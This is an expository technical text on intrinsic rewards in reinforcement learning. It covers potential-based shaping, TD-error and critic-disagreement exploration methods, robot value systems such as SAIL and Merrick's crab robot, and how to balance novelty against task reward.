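r = γV(s′) − V(s)

This reward equals the temporal-difference (TD) error of a move that brings no other reward. But if the critic's value estimates stay fixed, it can't make one policy score higher than another.

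Suppose the critic's value estimate is 2 at the start and 0 at the end, and the robot can take either of two routes between them, one through a place valued at 5 and the other through a place valued at 1. The discount factor is again 0.9.

| Route | First move | Second move, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the place valued at 5 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 0.9 × (0 − 5) = −4.5 | −2 |
| Through the place valued at 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | 0.9 × (0 − 1) = −0.9 | −2 |

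The promising route pays more at first and then takes it all back. To see why this always happens, write out the discounted rewards for a run of three moves:

[γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[γV(s₂) − V(s₁)] + γ²[γV(s₃) − V(s₂)] = γ³V(s₃) − V(s₀)

The value of each place along the way appears twice, once with a plus sign when the robot arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. The discounts match, so the two cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For a run of n moves, the total is

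γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀)

If the run ends in a place valued at 0, the total is −V(s₀). The same holds if the run goes on forever and the values have an upper limit, because γⁿ shrinks towards zero. Either way, the total depends only on where the robot started, so its actions cannot change the total.

The robot doesn't gain by going in circles either. In the example, the trip from the start to the place valued at 5 adds 2.5 to its total, and the trip back adds 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 − 5) = −2.88. The robot is then back at the start with a net loss of 0.38, and it still faces a total of −2 from there. Discounted over two steps, that −2 becomes −1.62, so the overall total is again −2. If the program rewarded rises in value and ignored falls, the robot could gain by circling, because it would collect 2.5 on every outward trip.

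Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a reward of this form to an external reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Their result holds when V is any fixed function of the state, which they called a potential. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of course notes, traces an earlier version to Porteus in 1975. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the link to potentials in physics and treats the reward as a gradient. Similarly, a hiker's net climb depends on the heights at the start and end of the walk, not on the path between them.

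The theorem helps designers give a learner hints. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that receives an extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. If the designer expresses the hint as a potential, the agent loses what it gained by reaching the ball when it moves away, so the external reward still determines which policy is best. But if there is no external reward, the theorem implies that every policy is equally good.

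A fixed value function can still affect what the learner tries first. Wiewiora proved that, for a learner that keeps its estimates in a table, adding the discounted change in a potential to the reward is equivalent to adding the potential to the initial estimates and leaving the reward unchanged. The proof assumes that the policy depends on the differences between the estimates for the available actions, as most policies do. The robot therefore starts out preferring places with high initial estimates, and if it finds no reward there, ordinary learning lowers the estimates until the preference is gone.

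The cancellation also depends on how runs end. If the experimenter stops a run at a place with a positive value, the term γⁿV(sₙ) is left over, and the robot does better by getting to a highly valued place quickly. This reward can therefore give a learner some guidance, but only if the value function already contains information about what is worth reaching. In *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019), for example, agents train on the discounted change in a value function learned from observation, including video. The paper introduces this reward as a gentler alternative to maximizing the learned value directly, which could leave an agent stuck in a mediocre area if some of the values were wrong.

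### When the critic is still learning

In practice the value function changes while the learner acts, so whether the rewards still cancel depends on which version of each value estimate the program uses.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the extra rewards cancel exactly if the program remembers the value a place had when the agent entered it and subtracts that same number when the agent leaves. This holds even if the values keep changing. They tested this in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, with an external reward of −1 per step and +100 at the goal. In one version, the program gave each square a new random value between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the values tended to be higher further from the goal, which encouraged the agent to walk the wrong way. Both kinds of agent took longer to learn than an agent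 without the extra reward, but over 100 repetitions they all learned the 41-step route.

A program that looks up both estimates afresh on every move gets a different total. Suppose the middle place has a value of 5 when the robot arrives, and an update lowers this to 4 before the robot leaves. The rewards are 2.5 and −4, and the discounted total is 2.5 − 3.6 = −1.1 instead of −2. If the update raises the value to 6, the total is −2.9. In general, each place sₜ along the way contributes an extra

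γᵗ[V(sₜ) on arrival − V(sₜ) on departure]

The learner can now prefer some routes to others because it gains reward by passing through places whose value estimates are falling and loses reward where they are rising. A designer is unlikely to want this preference. The extra terms that cause it disappear once the critic has finished learning.

In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the critic's current estimates, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. They prove that for a suitable range of η, the potential settles at η/(1 + η) times the true value under the external reward. In the charging-dock example, where the hallway's true value is 9, η = 0.05 gives a final potential of about 0.43. Without the dock's reward, the true value would be zero everywhere, so the potential would settle at zero too.

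Across a set of 40 Atari games, the score defined the task and the method's extra reward helped the agent learn it faster. The best overall setting of η was around 2, but the proof covers values only up to about 0.05 with a discount factor of 0.9, and less with the higher discount factors common in games. In the game-by-game comparison, Adamczyk and colleagues picked the best of six settings for each game, so those gains look larger than a user could expect from a single setting.

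### Rewarding the size of the error

The rewards on the two routes cancelled because some were positive and others negative. If the program instead uses the absolute value of each TD error, the route through the place valued at 5 earns 2.5 + 4.5 = 7.0, and the route through the place valued at 1 earns 1.1 + 0.9 = 2.0. The robot now prefers the route where the critic's forecasts are less consistent with each other and there is presumably more to learn.

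Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL*, built an agent called QXplore on this idea. Its critic estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. The exploration reward is

|r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|

where r is the external reward and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. A separate critic learns to forecast this exploration reward, and each critic has its own policy. One policy seeks external reward, while the other seeks out situations in which the external-reward critic is wrong. Each gathers experience in its own copy of the environment. Three-quarters of each critic's training data come from its own policy and the rest from the other's, so discoveries by the exploring policy can improve the policy that will do the task.

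Simmons-Edler and colleagues mention forerunners of this idea, including work from the early 1990s that rewarded errors in predicting just the next reward. They also mention a 2013 method by Gehring and Precup that steered a robot away from large TD errors, keeping it in situations its critic could predict well, for safety.

QXplore did best where the external reward gave some guidance before the agent reached the main reward. In one test, a simulated running robot received nothing near its starting point, −1 per step a little further out, and 100 per step once it had moved five units forward. The penalties produced large TD errors, which led the exploring policy outwards to the large reward. An agent using random network distillation, the copying-error measure of novelty, did much worse. QXplore also did far better than that agent on three tasks in which a robot arm had to move an object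 to a target that changed from run to run. The two did about equally well on a task that gave no reward until the running robot had covered five units. Each result comes from five training runs.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also changed parts of the design on this last task. When they replaced the TD error with the error in predicting only the next reward, the agent never found any reward. A critic's forecast takes in rewards several moves away, so one surprising reward can affect the errors on the moves leading up to it. Keeping the sign of the TD error, so that only better-than-expected outcomes paid, worked but was slower. (Some robots do use the signed error, as a measure of growing competence at a skill.)

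Late in training, the exploring policy began running up to the line where the reward started and stopping short, or jumping back and forth across it. These places were no longer new, but the forecasts there remained poor because small differences in movement determined whether the reward came. The behaviour provided training data about the boundary, though an observer who didn't know about the other policy might well have thought the robot had failed.

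Very bad outcomes also produce large TD errors, so the exploring policy is rewarded for reaching them as much as for reaching very good ones. For this reason, Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that the method may be unsuitable where failures have serious consequences.

### Making error-seeking more stable

Griesbach and D'Eramo returned to this approach in 2025 and identified three sources of instability. One is that the exploring policy may behave so differently from the task policy that its data are of little use for training the task policy. Their program therefore takes an action from each policy at every step and chooses between the two at random, favouring an action if its own policy's critic rates it much better than the other.

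Another problem is that an agent that adds up its errors can gain by wandering around to delay the end of a run, because the size of an error is never negative. Griesbach and D'Eramo replace the sum with the largest single discounted error still to come. On the route through the place valued at 5, this is 4.5, the larger of 2.5 and 0.9 × 5. A detour full of small errors does not increase it.

Finally, the reward changes as the task critic learns, much as novelty faded in the corridor. The program therefore runs 16 chosen state-action pairs through the task critic and gives the results to the exploring critic as extra input, so the exploring critic can account for the task critic's current predictions.

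Tests of the method covered eight simulated control tasks, each with three kinds of external reward, and used 20 training runs per version. With frequent, informative rewards, the method did about as well as the standard algorithms it was built on. It had some advantage when reward came only at the goal, and the gain was largest when every action also carried a penalty, which made doing nothing safer than exploring. On one such task, swinging up a pendulum, the standard algorithm Soft Actor-Critic reached the goal in none of its runs. On a hopping-robot task, the method didn't help even with the difficult rewards. Its extra networks also roughly double the computation. Tests with individual parts removed suggest that mixing the two policies contributed most.

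Griesbach and D'Eramo compared their method only with the algorithms it builds on, so these results don't show whether the size of the TD error is a better exploration reward than novelty. They also chose tasks in which random actions or a lucky starting position would occasionally produce a reward.

### Rewarding disagreement between critics

A large TD error doesn't always mean that the critic has something to learn. If a place pays 0 or 10 with equal probability and ends the run, the best possible forecast is 5, and the error is 5 in size on every visit. Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, avoid much of this problem by training several critics and rewarding the spread of their TD errors on the same move. If there are K critics with errors δ₁ to δ_K and an average of δ̄, the spread is

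σ = √[Σₖ(δₖ − δ̄)² / (K − 1)]

Suppose three critics all value the start at 2 but value the middle at 5, 3 and 1. For a move from the start to the middle with no reward, their TD errors are 2.5, 0.7 and −1.1, with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation σ of 1.8. If the move happens to give a reward of 10, every error rises by 10 and σ is still 1.8. Chance in the reward shifts all the errors equally, so σ reflects only how much the critics' forecasts disagree. As the critics train on the same experience, their forecasts converge and the exploration reward fades.

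Flennerhag and colleagues measure disagreement about TD errors rather than about the values themselves. They argue that disagreement about values would be less accurate, because a value estimate depends on many future moves the critics haven't been trained on. A TD error compares two neighbouring estimates, so errors common to both largely cancel. If the critics on average overestimate every value by 2, for example, the average TD error is off by only 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. In their tests, using disagreement about TD errors also led to better exploration.

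The exploring policy receives the external reward plus βσ, where β sets how much exploration matters. It has its own set of critics because, if σ were fed back into the critics that produced it, uncertainty would raise the reward and the higher reward would create more uncertainty. At the start of each run, the program picks one critic at random from either set and follows it until the run ends.

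One test was *Deep Sea*, a grid game in which only one of 2ᴺ possible policies earns a positive reward, where N is the grid size. In a harder version, a run sometimes fails by chance. Flennerhag and colleagues compared their method with six others, including random network distillation, and only theirs performed close to the best possible on both versions.

They also tested the disagreement reward on seven Atari games known to be hard to explore, and the average score relative to human players was 30% higher with it than without it. For six of the games, the table compares their results with published scores for two novelty methods. Training conditions differed, so only large gaps mean much.

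| Game | Same base agent, no exploration reward | Random network distillation | Never Give Up | Critic disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,061 | 10,070 | 10,400 | 5,233 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | −3 | 8,400 | 0 |
| *Private Eye* | 5,323 | 8,666 | 100,000 | 40,544 |
| *Solaris* | 3,787 | 3,282 | 4,900 | 14,712 |
| *Venture* | 1,971 | 1,859 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| *Gravitar* | 15,680 | 3,906 | 14,100 | 13,000 |

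Critic disagreement was far ahead of the other methods in *Solaris* but scored no points in *Pitfall!*, where points are extremely rare. Flennerhag and colleagues conclude that an agent must explore based on the states themselves to cover enough of *Pitfall!* and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Why critics agree on zero

In all these experiments, the critics predicted an external reward. Without that reward, as in the hallway with no dock, a critic's estimates stay at zero if they start there. What happens if they start at other values?

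The route goes from a start valued at 2, through a middle place valued at 5, to an end valued at 0. The critic corrects half of each error, and there is no reward anywhere. After one run, the middle's value falls to 2.5, while the start's rises to 3.25 because the middle was valued higher than the start. After two runs, the middle's value is 1.25 and the start's is 2.75. After ten, they are about 0.005 and 0.05. Zero is the only forecast consistent with a run that never gives a reward, so it is a fixed point, a state that further learning leaves unchanged.

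Using several critics doesn't avoid this problem. The three that valued the middle at 5, 3 and 1 produced a σ of 1.8 on the first move. If they all learn from this route at the same rate, σ falls to about 0.02 after ten runs. Their estimates have converged on the correct value, since the total future reward is zero. But by this measure the robot has nothing left to explore, even though it may have seen only one corridor of the building.

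A constant reward leads to the same outcome. If every move gives a reward of 1, the run never ends, and the discount factor is 0.9, then the correct value of every place is 10. With these values, the TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0.

Neural networks can delay the disappearance of the signal, because a network trained to output zero at the places the robot has visited may output something else at places it hasn't. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained small networks to output zero over part of a number line and found that their outputs drifted away from zero outside that range. In an environment without reward, TD errors would therefore be largest in unfamiliar places, and the exploring policy would head there. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recognise this as a form of novelty-seeking and compare it to random network distillation with a constant as the target. The effect depends on the network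 generalizing badly, since a network that correctly extended zero to unvisited places would give no signal.

Ensembles have a similar weakness. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer point out that if an agent has only ever observed zero reward, critics trained on that experience will not predict a positive reward, however many there are. They therefore add a different fixed random function to each critic's output. Each critic learns to cancel its function in the places the agent has visited, but the critics still disagree elsewhere because their functions differ. Flennerhag and colleagues found such functions essential in *Deep Sea*, although they brought no significant gain in the Atari games.

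The random functions, which the designer supplies, keep exploration going but contain no information about what is valuable. Without external reward, the disagreement they produce mainly reflects where the robot has little experience, so it is another measure of novelty.

Designers can also train the critics to predict something else. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 self-generated rewards in a test with no external reward. Each action revealed a reading of a different signal, meant to resemble a robot's sensor data, and a separate predictor estimated that signal's average. Some signals drifted, some were mostly noise and some were easy to learn. The aim was to choose actions that made all the predictors accurate.

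Here the errors had a source other than reward, so they didn't all shrink to zero. Simple rewards based on how much a predictor had just changed worked well, provided each predictor slowed its own learning when it could make no progress. Otherwise a noisy signal would keep changing the predictor, and the robot would receive a reward for every change. The test had only one state, so it didn't show whether an agent could reach distant places where learning was possible. Someone also had to choose which signals to predict.

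### Directing exploration and starting it

Value error can help a learner use a reward once one exists. In one of Griesbach and D'Eramo's tasks, a robot arm had to pick up a box and move it to a target, with a reward only for success. The box sometimes started on the target by chance, so every agent occasionally received the reward, but only Soft Actor-Critic with the error-seeking addition learned anything from it. A critic's errors can also direct the learner to unfamiliar places near a known reward, which a novelty count can't distinguish from other places that are equally unfamiliar.

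The *Pitfall!* result shows the limit of using disagreement between critics to guide exploration. The game score was available as a reward throughout, but the agent didn't find the points that would have made its critics' estimates differ. It needed an incentive to visit places with no known connection to reward, which the novelty method that scored 8,400 provided.

Critics can also forecast a novelty reward, as they did in the corridor. Their errors then show where those forecasts are poor, and this signal lasts as long as novelty keeps appearing. The critic helps the robot plan a route to the unexplored cupboard, but the reward for going there still comes from the novelty measure.

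## Combining the signals in a working system

The designer of a working robot has to decide how much to weigh novelty against a person's approval, and how quickly the robot should revise its estimates. Huang and Weng (2002) worked through these choices for the robot SAIL in *Novelty and Reinforcement Learning in the Value System of Developmental Robots*. SAIL was a human-sized machine at Michigan State University with two cameras. In the experiments, its neck had seven positions, and it could stay where it was or turn one position left or right. A person could reward it with +1 or punish it with −1, so it learned from external feedback as well as from its own signals.

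### How SAIL decides where to look

SAIL stores the views it has seen. For each view and each of the three actions, it keeps a forecast of the next image and a value estimate Q. After every action, the program compares the forecast with what the cameras recorded:

n = √[(1/m) Σⱼ (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)²/σⱼ²]

Here x′ⱼ is the forecast for input j (for instance, one colour value of one pixel), xⱼ is the recorded value, m is the number of inputs, and σⱼ² is a running average of the squared errors for that input. Huang and Weng call n novelty, but it measures surprise, because it compares an observation with an expectation. Dividing by σⱼ² puts all the inputs on a common scale. An input that keeps changing at random then contributes about 1 to the average, however small the changes, because its new errors are about as large as its recent ones.

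The program then adds the three signals:

r = w₁p + w₂g + w₃n

The punishment signal p is −1 when the person punishes the robot, the reward signal g is 1 when the person rewards it, and both are otherwise 0. The weights add up to 1. Punishment has the largest weight and novelty the smallest, because animals change their behaviour faster after punishment than after other kinds of feedback. If, for example, the weights are 0.5 for punishment, 0.3 for reward and 0.2 for novelty, the robot earns 0.2 for staring at an unpredictable toy (n = 1). If the person punishes it for staring, the total drops to −0.3. A dull view (n = 0) that the person rewards earns 0.3.

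This combined reward trains the value estimates by Q-learning, a standard method that applies the TD error to the value of an action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + κ[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In the first simulations the learning rate κ was 0.8 and the discount factor γ was 0.9. Updating every stored view after each action would take too long on a real robot, so the program keeps a queue of recently visited views and updates only those.

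SAIL does not always take the action with the highest value. It chooses each action with probability

P(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

where the sum runs over the three actions and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose staring has a value of 1 and both turns have a value of 0. At a temperature of 10, SAIL stares 36% of the time, which is hardly more than chance. At 1 it stares 58% of the time, and at 0.1 almost always.

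### Four simulations and a real toy

In the first simulation, SAIL received no rewards or punishments from a person. The value of staring started at 1 and the values of turning at 0, so the robot began by staring. A predictable view gives no reward, and each further stare multiplies the value of staring by 0.92 (1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9), so 28 stares would cut it to a tenth. Turning brought rewards at first because the robot could not yet predict the views on either side, but those rewards also stopped. After about 300 steps all three values had reached zero, and SAIL chose among the actions at random. Zero is the correct forecast of reward once the robot can predict everything it sees, as it was for the critics that trained without an external reward.

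The second simulation added a teacher who rewarded left turns and punished the other two actions, and SAIL came to turn left most often. In the third, the simulator showed a randomly chosen picture of a moving toy whenever the robot looked straight ahead. SAIL kept failing to predict that view, so the value of staring stayed positive and it stared more than it turned. In the fourth, the teacher punished staring at the toy and rewarded right turns, and after training SAIL turned right almost every time.

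In *Developmental Learning with Applications to Attention, Task Transfer and User Presence Detection*, Huang (2005) repeated the simulations with all values starting at zero and found the same pattern, so the initial preference for staring did not cause the results.

Huang also tested the system on the real robot, SAIL. It explored a room by itself for 200 steps, and then the experimenters started moving toys at one of its neck positions. The robot looked at the toys from about step 230 to 270. Between steps 297 and 329, the trainers punished it twice for staring and once for turning right, and rewarded it twice for turning left. After those five signals, the robot preferred to turn left, even when the toys made staring highly novel.

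These are demonstrations rather than controlled tests, since Huang and Weng did not compare SAIL with a version that lacked the novelty term. The task was also limited to choosing where to look. The simulations still separate the two signals quite clearly. The self-generated reward gave the robot something to do before anyone taught it. Huang's main argument for novelty is that it is available at every moment, while a teacher's rewards are sparse. But novelty produced a lasting preference only where the view never became predictable, and elsewhere any lasting preference came from the teacher.

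### Four rewards for a crab robot

In *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning by Robots*, Merrick (2010) tested what a Lego robot shaped roughly like a crab would learn without external reward. One motor drove its left legs and another its right legs. It sensed its motors' movement and position, and an accelerometer measured its acceleration and tilt. The robot grouped similar readings into postures and learned by Q-learning.

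Merrick compared four rewards:

- **Novelty** follows Stanley's equation for habituation.
- **Interest** follows an inverted U like the one described earlier, but is negative at very low novelty.
- **Competence** depends on the Q-learning error. A posture earns 1 if the robot keeps returning to it and is still learning from it, or looks likely to start learning from it soon. Otherwise it earns −1.
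- **Random reward** is a random number between −1 and 1, for comparison.

The competence reward is circular because it is computed from the error in forecasts of that same reward. The rule turns even a small error into a reward of 1 or −1, so these forecasts need not all shrink to zero.

Each reward had five runs of 4,000 steps, about half an hour each. Merrick defined stability as the share of time the robot spent in cycles, which are repeated sequences of postures. Novelty, interest and competence all gave significantly higher stability than random reward, but stability still averaged under half. The three did not differ significantly from one another, though with only five runs each, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

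The robots did use their cycles differently.

| Reward | Most common cycle length, in actions | Typical use of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3 | several short spells |
| Interest | 2 | several short spells |
| Competence | 2 | one longer spell |
| Random | 1 | holding a posture |

Robots with the novelty or interest reward came back to the same cycle up to three times. This makes sense because a posture's novelty recovers while the robot does something else. Competence in this system does not fade when the robot stops practising, so the competence reward gave no similar reason to return.

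None of the four rewards led the crab robot to walk. In its usual cycles, one motor stopped while the other moved back and forth, raising and lowering the legs. Some cycles were as long as 106 postures, but the robot repeated these only two or three times, and they had no clear function. Each reward depended on how new or learnable a posture was, or on chance, and none favoured travelling any distance.

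An earlier robot, the Ant, had learned to walk with a variation on the competence reward. It had one motor for all its legs, and it walked by cycling through ten postures. Merrick had set its initial Q-values to 1, which led it to explore widely, and had penalized it for holding a posture. On the crab, which had two motors, the same approach produced about 600 different postures, compared with about 300 for the novelty, interest and competence rewards, and the robot's early behaviour was very unstable. The approach therefore didn't carry over from one motor to two, even though the penalty already encouraged movement.

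Merrick also tried an interest reward without the negative part, and the robot never moved. On the interest curve worked out earlier, a completely familiar stimulus still gets a reward of 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying put forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, while every untried action has a value of 0. Merrick's robots always took the action with the highest value, so this one would stay put. Subtracting 0.1 from the curve changes the reward to −0.05 and the value of staying put to −0.5, which is below 0, so the robot tries something else. Occasional random actions would also have made it move, but Merrick preferred an aversion to the familiar because it gives exploration some structure. The motionless robot had very high stability because it repeated a single cycle the whole time, so a stability score means little without the number and length of the cycles.

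Novelty was the simplest reward in the comparison, and Merrick had expected sensor noise to distract the novelty-seeking robot more than the interest-seeking one, but it did about as well. Her explanation is that a random reading rarely occurs often enough for the robot to learn an action that produces it.

### Adding signals or using them as gates

SAIL adds its signals together, so a large enough value of one can offset another. With the illustrative weights above, a novelty of 2.5 cancels a punishment. Designers can avoid such trade-offs by using a self-generated signal as a gate, which controls how much the learner explores without adding to its reward.

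Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, used novelty and competence in this way. Their robot policy had already learned a set of tasks and continued to train on rewards for success, with random noise added to its actions for exploration. Such training can destroy the policy's ability to do one task while its average score still looks good. This happened in two of three runs with a fixed amount of noise, and in every run measured to iteration 200 when a network learned how much noise to add. It happened in none of three runs when novelty and competence controlled the noise. These are small samples. The method did not change the task reward, so the robot could not gain reward by seeking novelty at the expense of its task.

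*Venture* extends this idea with a third signal, how widely the policy's proposed actions vary. Yardımcı multiplies the noise by 1.4 when the situation is new, competence is low and the proposals vary widely, and by 0.4 in the opposite case. The paper has no training runs with this gate yet.

A gate is limited because noise only varies what the robot already does. Yardımcı cites work by Kingetsu and colleagues in which training with noise alone produced some successes on 10 of 27 tasks that had started with none, while the other 17 stayed at zero. Reaching a solution that needs many new steps may require a reward for going somewhere new, which brings back the problem of how much weight to give that reward.

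### Matching the scales

A small reward on every step can outweigh a large reward that comes once. If a robot receives a novelty reward of 0.01 on each step and the discount factor is 0.99, those rewards have a total discounted value of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as an immediate reward of 1 for success. If the success is 100 steps away, its discounted value is only 0.37.

*Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) puts the two rewards on a common scale by estimating the value of a steady stream of the current novelty reward and multiplying the task reward by three times that amount. The factor of three allows for the discounting of distant goals. The forecasts of the two rewards share most of a neural network, so without a common scale the larger reward would change the shared part more, as if it had a higher learning rate.

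A more common method is to divide the novelty reward by a measure of its recent variation. *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards* (2022), for example, uses the standard deviation of the discounted novelty returns. This keeps the reward at a similar scale across environments and stages of training, but the designer still has to decide how large the reward for a typical amount of novelty should be.

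Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation also partly undoes their fading, because the standard deviation shrinks along with them. Half-familiar places can then still give large rewards, as they can with the running average in Yardımcı's method, so a robot with scaled rewards may not become bored as SAIL did.

### One critic or two

SAIL adds its signals before learning, so a single value estimate covers all of them. A system could instead train one critic on the external reward and another on the self-generated reward, then add their value estimates when choosing an action.

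For a given policy, the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their individual values. Suppose the corridor's forecasts are 0.5 for external reward and 0.1 for novelty, and the cupboard's are 0.2 and 0.8. If novelty has a weight of 0.5, the cupboard scores higher, at 0.60 to the corridor's 0.55. If the weight is 0.1, the corridor scores higher, at 0.51 to 0.28. With a separate critic for each reward, the designer can change the weight without first retraining the forecasts, though the forecasts will need to adapt once the robot's behaviour changes. *Agent57* (2020) proves that when both critics learn about the best policy for the combined reward, the weighted sum of their estimates converges to the values a single critic would learn.

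Separate critics are useful because the two rewards behave differently. A task usually keeps giving the same reward for the same result, whereas the reward for novelty fades. Separate critics can also use different discount factors and treat the end of a game differently. The score forecast stops when the player dies, but the novelty forecast can continue into the next game, so that dying doesn't end all future novelty.

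The evidence for two critics is mixed. Burda and colleagues found that a single critic did slightly better when both forecasts stopped at the end of a game. When only the novelty forecast continued, which requires two critics, the agent explored more rooms and had a similar average score. In *RLeXplore* (2024), two critics outperformed simply adding the signals in a maze game with rare rewards.

Forecasts from a single critic are also hard to interpret. The critic in *Venture* forecasts success and novelty together, so for a task that the robot never solves, the entire forecast is novelty. Yardımcı wants to use this forecast to measure competence, but in a preliminary check it was a poor measure, even in familiar situations where the proposed actions agreed. On the robot's own tasks, the success rate was 0.66 whether the forecast was high or low. An ensemble of critics may do better, and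 the full evaluation is to include one.

### How fast to learn and forget

The learning rate determines how long a reward affects behaviour. In one of Huang and Weng's experiments with the real SAIL robot, the rate started at 0.9 and dropped to about 0.3 when people gave rewards. Suppose a reward has raised an action's estimated value to 1, the next three tries earn nothing, and future value is ignored. With a rate of 0.9, each try leaves a tenth of the previous estimate, so 0.001 remains after the third. With a rate of 0.3, about 0.34 remains. A person's rewards therefore affected SAIL's behaviour for much longer than novelty did.

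Huang later gave each stored view its own learning rate, which started high and fell to a constant level as the view became familiar. In these experiments the rate stayed between 0.5 and 1, too high for the estimates ever to settle completely. Huang accepted this because a robot in a changing environment has to keep responding to recent rewards. Merrick made a related choice for the competence reward, using different rates for learning and forgetting so that the crab would learn faster than it forgot.

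Huang also found that a constant temperature caused trouble outside the simulator. With a high temperature, the robot was likely to turn away from something new as soon as it saw it, and with a low one it could get stuck on one action. In the revised system, each view had its own temperature, which started low so that the robot would stare, rose so that it would look elsewhere, and dropped again after about ten visits.

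### How much novelty should be worth

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a self-generated reward that never fades completely may keep the learner from reaching the best policy for the task, and describes reducing the reward's weight over time. Yardımcı chose not to reduce the weight in *Venture*, because a robot that has solved a task may still find a faster solution and a real robot's surroundings keep changing.

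Instead, he fixed the weight by comparing novelty with success. The training reward is

r′ = r + βn

where r is 1 for completing a task and n is the positive part of the standardized copying error. At the start of training, the program chooses β so that the novelty from an average episode is worth a tenth of a success. A robot that failed its task in order to see something new would therefore lose out, unless the detour brought it as much extra novelty as ten average episodes.

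To check whether the balance would hold, Yardımcı replayed 900 stored episodes while the novelty network continued to learn. The novelty return fell to between 0.04 and 0.05 of a success over the next four rounds of training, then rose to between 0.08 and 0.09, close to the target. This result depended on taking the initial mean and standard deviation from the first batch of data. When they started at 0 and 1 instead, the return averaged 2.3 to 2.9 successes from the fifth round on, so a robot could earn more reward by looking for novelty than by completing its task.

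Even with the balance right, the novelty reward did not achieve its main purpose. Over most of a training run, the robot attempted 65 tasks that it had never solved. It succeeded in 3 of 1,156 attempts with the reward and 5 of 1,106 without it. On ten tasks that it already knew and did not practise during training, the robot succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts at the start. At the end, it succeeded in 75 with the reward and 66 without it, but the difference between those two results could be due to chance.

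Two shorter runs used half and double the standard weight on the novelty reward. After a fifth of the full training time, the robot succeeded in 199 of 300 attempts at the ten known tasks with no novelty reward, 209 with half the weight, 215 with the standard weight and 218 with double. The starting policy, before this training, succeeded in 231. The increase with weight suggests that novelty reward may help to preserve old skills, but the evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single training run.

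Yardımcı proposes checking whether the robot reached more novel states to find out why the new tasks remained unsolved. If it did not, the reward was too weak and β should be higher. If it did, novelty was the wrong thing to reward, and learning progress might be a better choice.

### Letting the task set the weight

A single weight treats all novelty as equally useful. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to give each state its own weight. The network raises the weight where surprise tends to come before high external reward and lowers it elsewhere. In simple grid games with rare rewards, agents learned faster and more steadily with this method than with a fixed weight.

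However, the method can't learn useful weights until the agent has earned some external reward. Before then, all returns are zero and don't correlate with anything, so the weights are affected only by a penalty that pulls them towards a default. The agent therefore relies on a weight the designer chose during the hardest part of exploration.

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used evolutionary search to find reward weights that change during training. The agents solved small puzzles with keys and doors. Besides the task reward, they received three smaller ones: for causing a change in their own position, direction or load, for visiting rarely seen states, and for being close to the goal. The last reward requires someone to tell the program where the goal is. The search tested populations of 12 schedules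 over 15 generations and kept the schedule whose agent earned the most task reward.

On one puzzle, agents averaged 0.67 with the task reward alone and between 0.67 and 0.74 with schedules from four different search methods. On the other, the task reward alone gave 0.87. The best schedule reached 0.90, but two of the search methods produced schedules that averaged 0.27 and earned no reward in seven of ten training runs. The search methods scored each schedule by training one agent from one random starting point, so these schedules had probably done well in the search by luck. Novelty had the largest weight early in training on both puzzles.

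Both approaches use external reward to decide how much weight to give a self-generated reward. They suit tasks where success is rare but measurable. A robot like Merrick's crab receives no external reward, so it would have no way to tune that weight.

### Choosing memories instead of actions

A learner can also use these signals without treating them as a reward for its actions. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (Khadangi, 2026) uses them to decide what a language model should store. Khadangi designed the model, TRC2, to forget less of earlier collections of text as it trains on new ones.

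One part of TRC2 predicts the model's next internal state from its present one. A slow copy of this predictor follows behind as a running average. The self-generated reward is a form of learning progress:

r = max(0, c_fast − c_slow)

where c measures how closely a prediction matches the state that follows, with 1 for a perfect match in direction. A critic forecasts this reward, and it too has a slow copy. The size of the slow critic's TD error is the surprise score.

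Suppose the fast predictor scores 0.80 and the slow one 0.75, so the reward is the difference, 0.05. If the slow critic values the present state at 0.30 and the next at 0.20, and the discount factor is 0.9, the TD error is 0.05 + 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.07. The surprise score is its absolute value, 0.07. In each stretch of text, the program stores the states with the eight highest surprise scores, excluding any whose score doesn't exceed a threshold that it adjusts during training. The model can retrieve these states when it processes later text. Surprise scores rose when the training text changed to a new collection and fell again as the model adapted to it.

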